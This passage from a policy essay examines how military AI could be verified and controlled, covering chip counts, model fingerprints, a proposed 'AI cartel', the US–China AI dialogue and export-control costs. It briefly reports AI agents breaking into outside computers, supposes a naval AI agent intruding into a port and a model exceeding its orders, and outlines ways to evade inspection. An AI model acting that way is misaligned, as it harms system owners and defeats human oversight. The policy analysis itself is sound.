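| A site has no more than 10,000 AI chips | The number of chips and the site's power use | Chips at undeclared sites |
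| Nobody trains a model above an agreed size | Records from the chips, if inspectors may see them | Smaller training runs, including military fine-tuning |
| A drone carries only the tested version of a model | A digital fingerprint of the file | New prompts and data feeds, or a second model elsewhere |
| A headquarters never asks a model for targets | Almost nothing | Requests and answers on a secret network |
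| A person approves each attack | Written procedures and perhaps a demonstration | Whether that person has time to disagree |

A digital fingerprint is a short code that software calculates from a file and that changes if anyone alters the file. An inspector could compare the fingerprint of the model on a drone with that of the tested model without reading the parameters. This would help detect updates to the model, but not a change in the drone's orders from watching a road to attacking the trucks on it.

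Vaynman and Volpe say that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart and closely intertwined. They reject the popular idea of an "IAEA for AI". An inspector at a nuclear power plant learns little about a country's aircraft or tanks, but an inspector checking how an army uses a general-purpose model might need to see the model's algorithms and training data and the army's plans for using it. That would expose military weaknesses and trade secrets, so each side would have good reason to keep inspectors out.

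Calling efforts to control AI itself "doomed to fail" goes too far. Counting chips at a declared site reveals much less than reading a headquarters' prompts, and a model's fingerprint reveals almost nothing about how the model works. But these checks mainly show how much AI a country can produce and which version it has installed, so they are poor evidence of how that country would fight.

### The proposed "AI cartel"

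Vaynman and Volpe doubt that rivals can limit AI itself, so they want the leading states and companies to make military AI easier to recognise. The idea comes partly from the history of rockets. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had moved missiles into hardened underground silos, while space rockets stayed above ground, so outsiders could tell which were weapons.

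Members of the proposed "AI cartel" would set common standards for military AI. These might require every military system to carry a cryptographic mark, run on special chips or isolated networks, and produce records of its decisions that people can interpret. Members would audit one another and refuse to supply military AI to countries that did not adopt the standards. The cartel is modeled on the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate exports of civilian nuclear technology and require safeguards from buyers.

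Companies might join because they would lose business by staying out. American chemical manufacturers supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. Governments are also major buyers of AI and can require the standards in their contracts.

But the rocket example also shows a weakness, because states put missiles in silos to protect them from attack, and the visible difference was a side effect. Armies likewise already want isolated networks, for secrecy. But a cryptographic mark mainly helps the other side's inspectors, and an army could run an unmarked commercial model beside the marked one. US policy is also moving away from separation, towards rapid military use of commercial models. Decision records are limited too, since no developer can yet fully explain why a large model produced a particular output.

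A cartel must also be able to exclude others. Vaynman and Volpe argue that no single country could impose rules on everyone, because AI development is widely spread and lacks the choke points of technologies that depend on rare materials. This also weakens their own proposal, because a country excluded from the cartel could download an open-weight model, which it could not do with enriched uranium.

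They accept that their plan works only if a member that cheats gains no more than a small and brief advantage, and if the rules do not expose companies' secrets. If Weisiger and Fearon are right that AGI would not bring a sudden, decisive lead, the first condition might hold. But leaders who expect such a lead would still have a strong reason to cheat.

A narrower version looks more practical. States could require large weapons such as missile launchers to accept commands only through a simple, separate control unit that inspectors can examine. Inspectors would learn little from the unit about the model that planned the mission, but they could confirm that nothing launches unless a person presses a button. This would not work for cheap drones, which are too numerous to inspect and easy to rewire.

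### The US–China dialogue

Any such cartel would need the United States and China. The two governments held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. They began a new dialogue in September 2026, led by Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, according to Taiwan's United Daily News. After a summit between Trump and Xi in Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The name in the Chinese text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". In both texts, the governments promise to exchange views on risks and benefits and to have a channel for reporting AI incidents.

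In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that the two sides would also share methods of testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That aim is modest but realistic, because two governments can compare ways of testing whether a model exceeds its orders without revealing the results for their own weapons.

The incident channel could prevent a misunderstanding like the one Fujimoto and Benz worry about. After OpenAI's agents broke into outside computers this year, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asked how Washington or Beijing would assure the other that a similar break-in was not a deliberate attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes both LaRoche and the investor Stephen Wu, who says much depends on how the text defines an "incident" and who is at each end of the line.

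Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents. That condition is demanding, since fewer than 30% of the 24 countries in a World Internet Conference study had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses. Armed forces are even less likely to report. For example, if a Chinese naval AI agent broke into an American port's computers during a secret test, a quick call might prevent retaliation, but Beijing would have to admit to the test.

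Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". If he described it accurately, the understanding goes well beyond Biden and Xi's promise in Lima, which covered only nuclear weapons. It would apply to any kind of AI, including a general-purpose model, so nobody would have to define AGI.

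But no written statement from the talks mentions the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's Xinhua news agency reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or be monitored. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from the Czech site Centrum.cz, asks whether a commander would have to confirm each attack or could approve the whole operation. If approving the operation is enough, one approval at the start of a campaign like the one in Iran could cover 13,000 strikes.

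Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless there are clear rules on which decisions people must make. This risk applies to both countries, and Bessent's wording does not address it.

The US and Chinese governments had confirmed another round of AI talks for 27 November, but neither appears to have published any results by early December. The likely topics were civilian. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to Chinese state television, listed common definitions of serious risks, rules for reporting incidents and a larger role for other countries. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". For now the dialogue is a confidence-building measure and does not limit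 which AI systems either military may connect to weapons.

### What the controls cost

Controls on chips and computing also affect people who have nothing to do with weapons. If a Brazilian university orders advanced AI chips for medical research, its supplier may now need a US licence. Data-centre operators in friendly countries have to find out who ultimately owns their customers. If an operator refuses to share this information, the US government presumes its supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Operators that already serve restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

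Few academic researchers rent close to 750 advanced chips, so the threshold does not affect most of them. US officials will also consider licences for data centres case by case. A ban on publishing weights would harm research more. Scientists use open-weight models to study how models fail, which is much harder when a company lets them see only the answers. Some of that work, such as finding signs of poisoned training data, would also help armed forces.

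Controls can also weaken a country's defences. A model that finds faults in software can help an attacker break into a hospital's systems or help the hospital repair them first, so a rule that keeps the model from attackers may also keep it from hospitals. Bessent argues that the American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people use in cyberattacks. To Vima reports that leading Chinese companies want to export open-weight models. If the United States restricted its own, allied armies might build their systems on Chinese models instead. Chip controls give China another reason to make its own chips, and once it can, Washington will lose its best means of control.

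Rules on final use avoid most of these problems. A requirement to test a model before its output can reach a launcher places no burden on a hospital, a university or a start-up. But the requirement depends on the armed force to police itself, because its rivals, and often the company that made the model, cannot see what the launcher is connected to.
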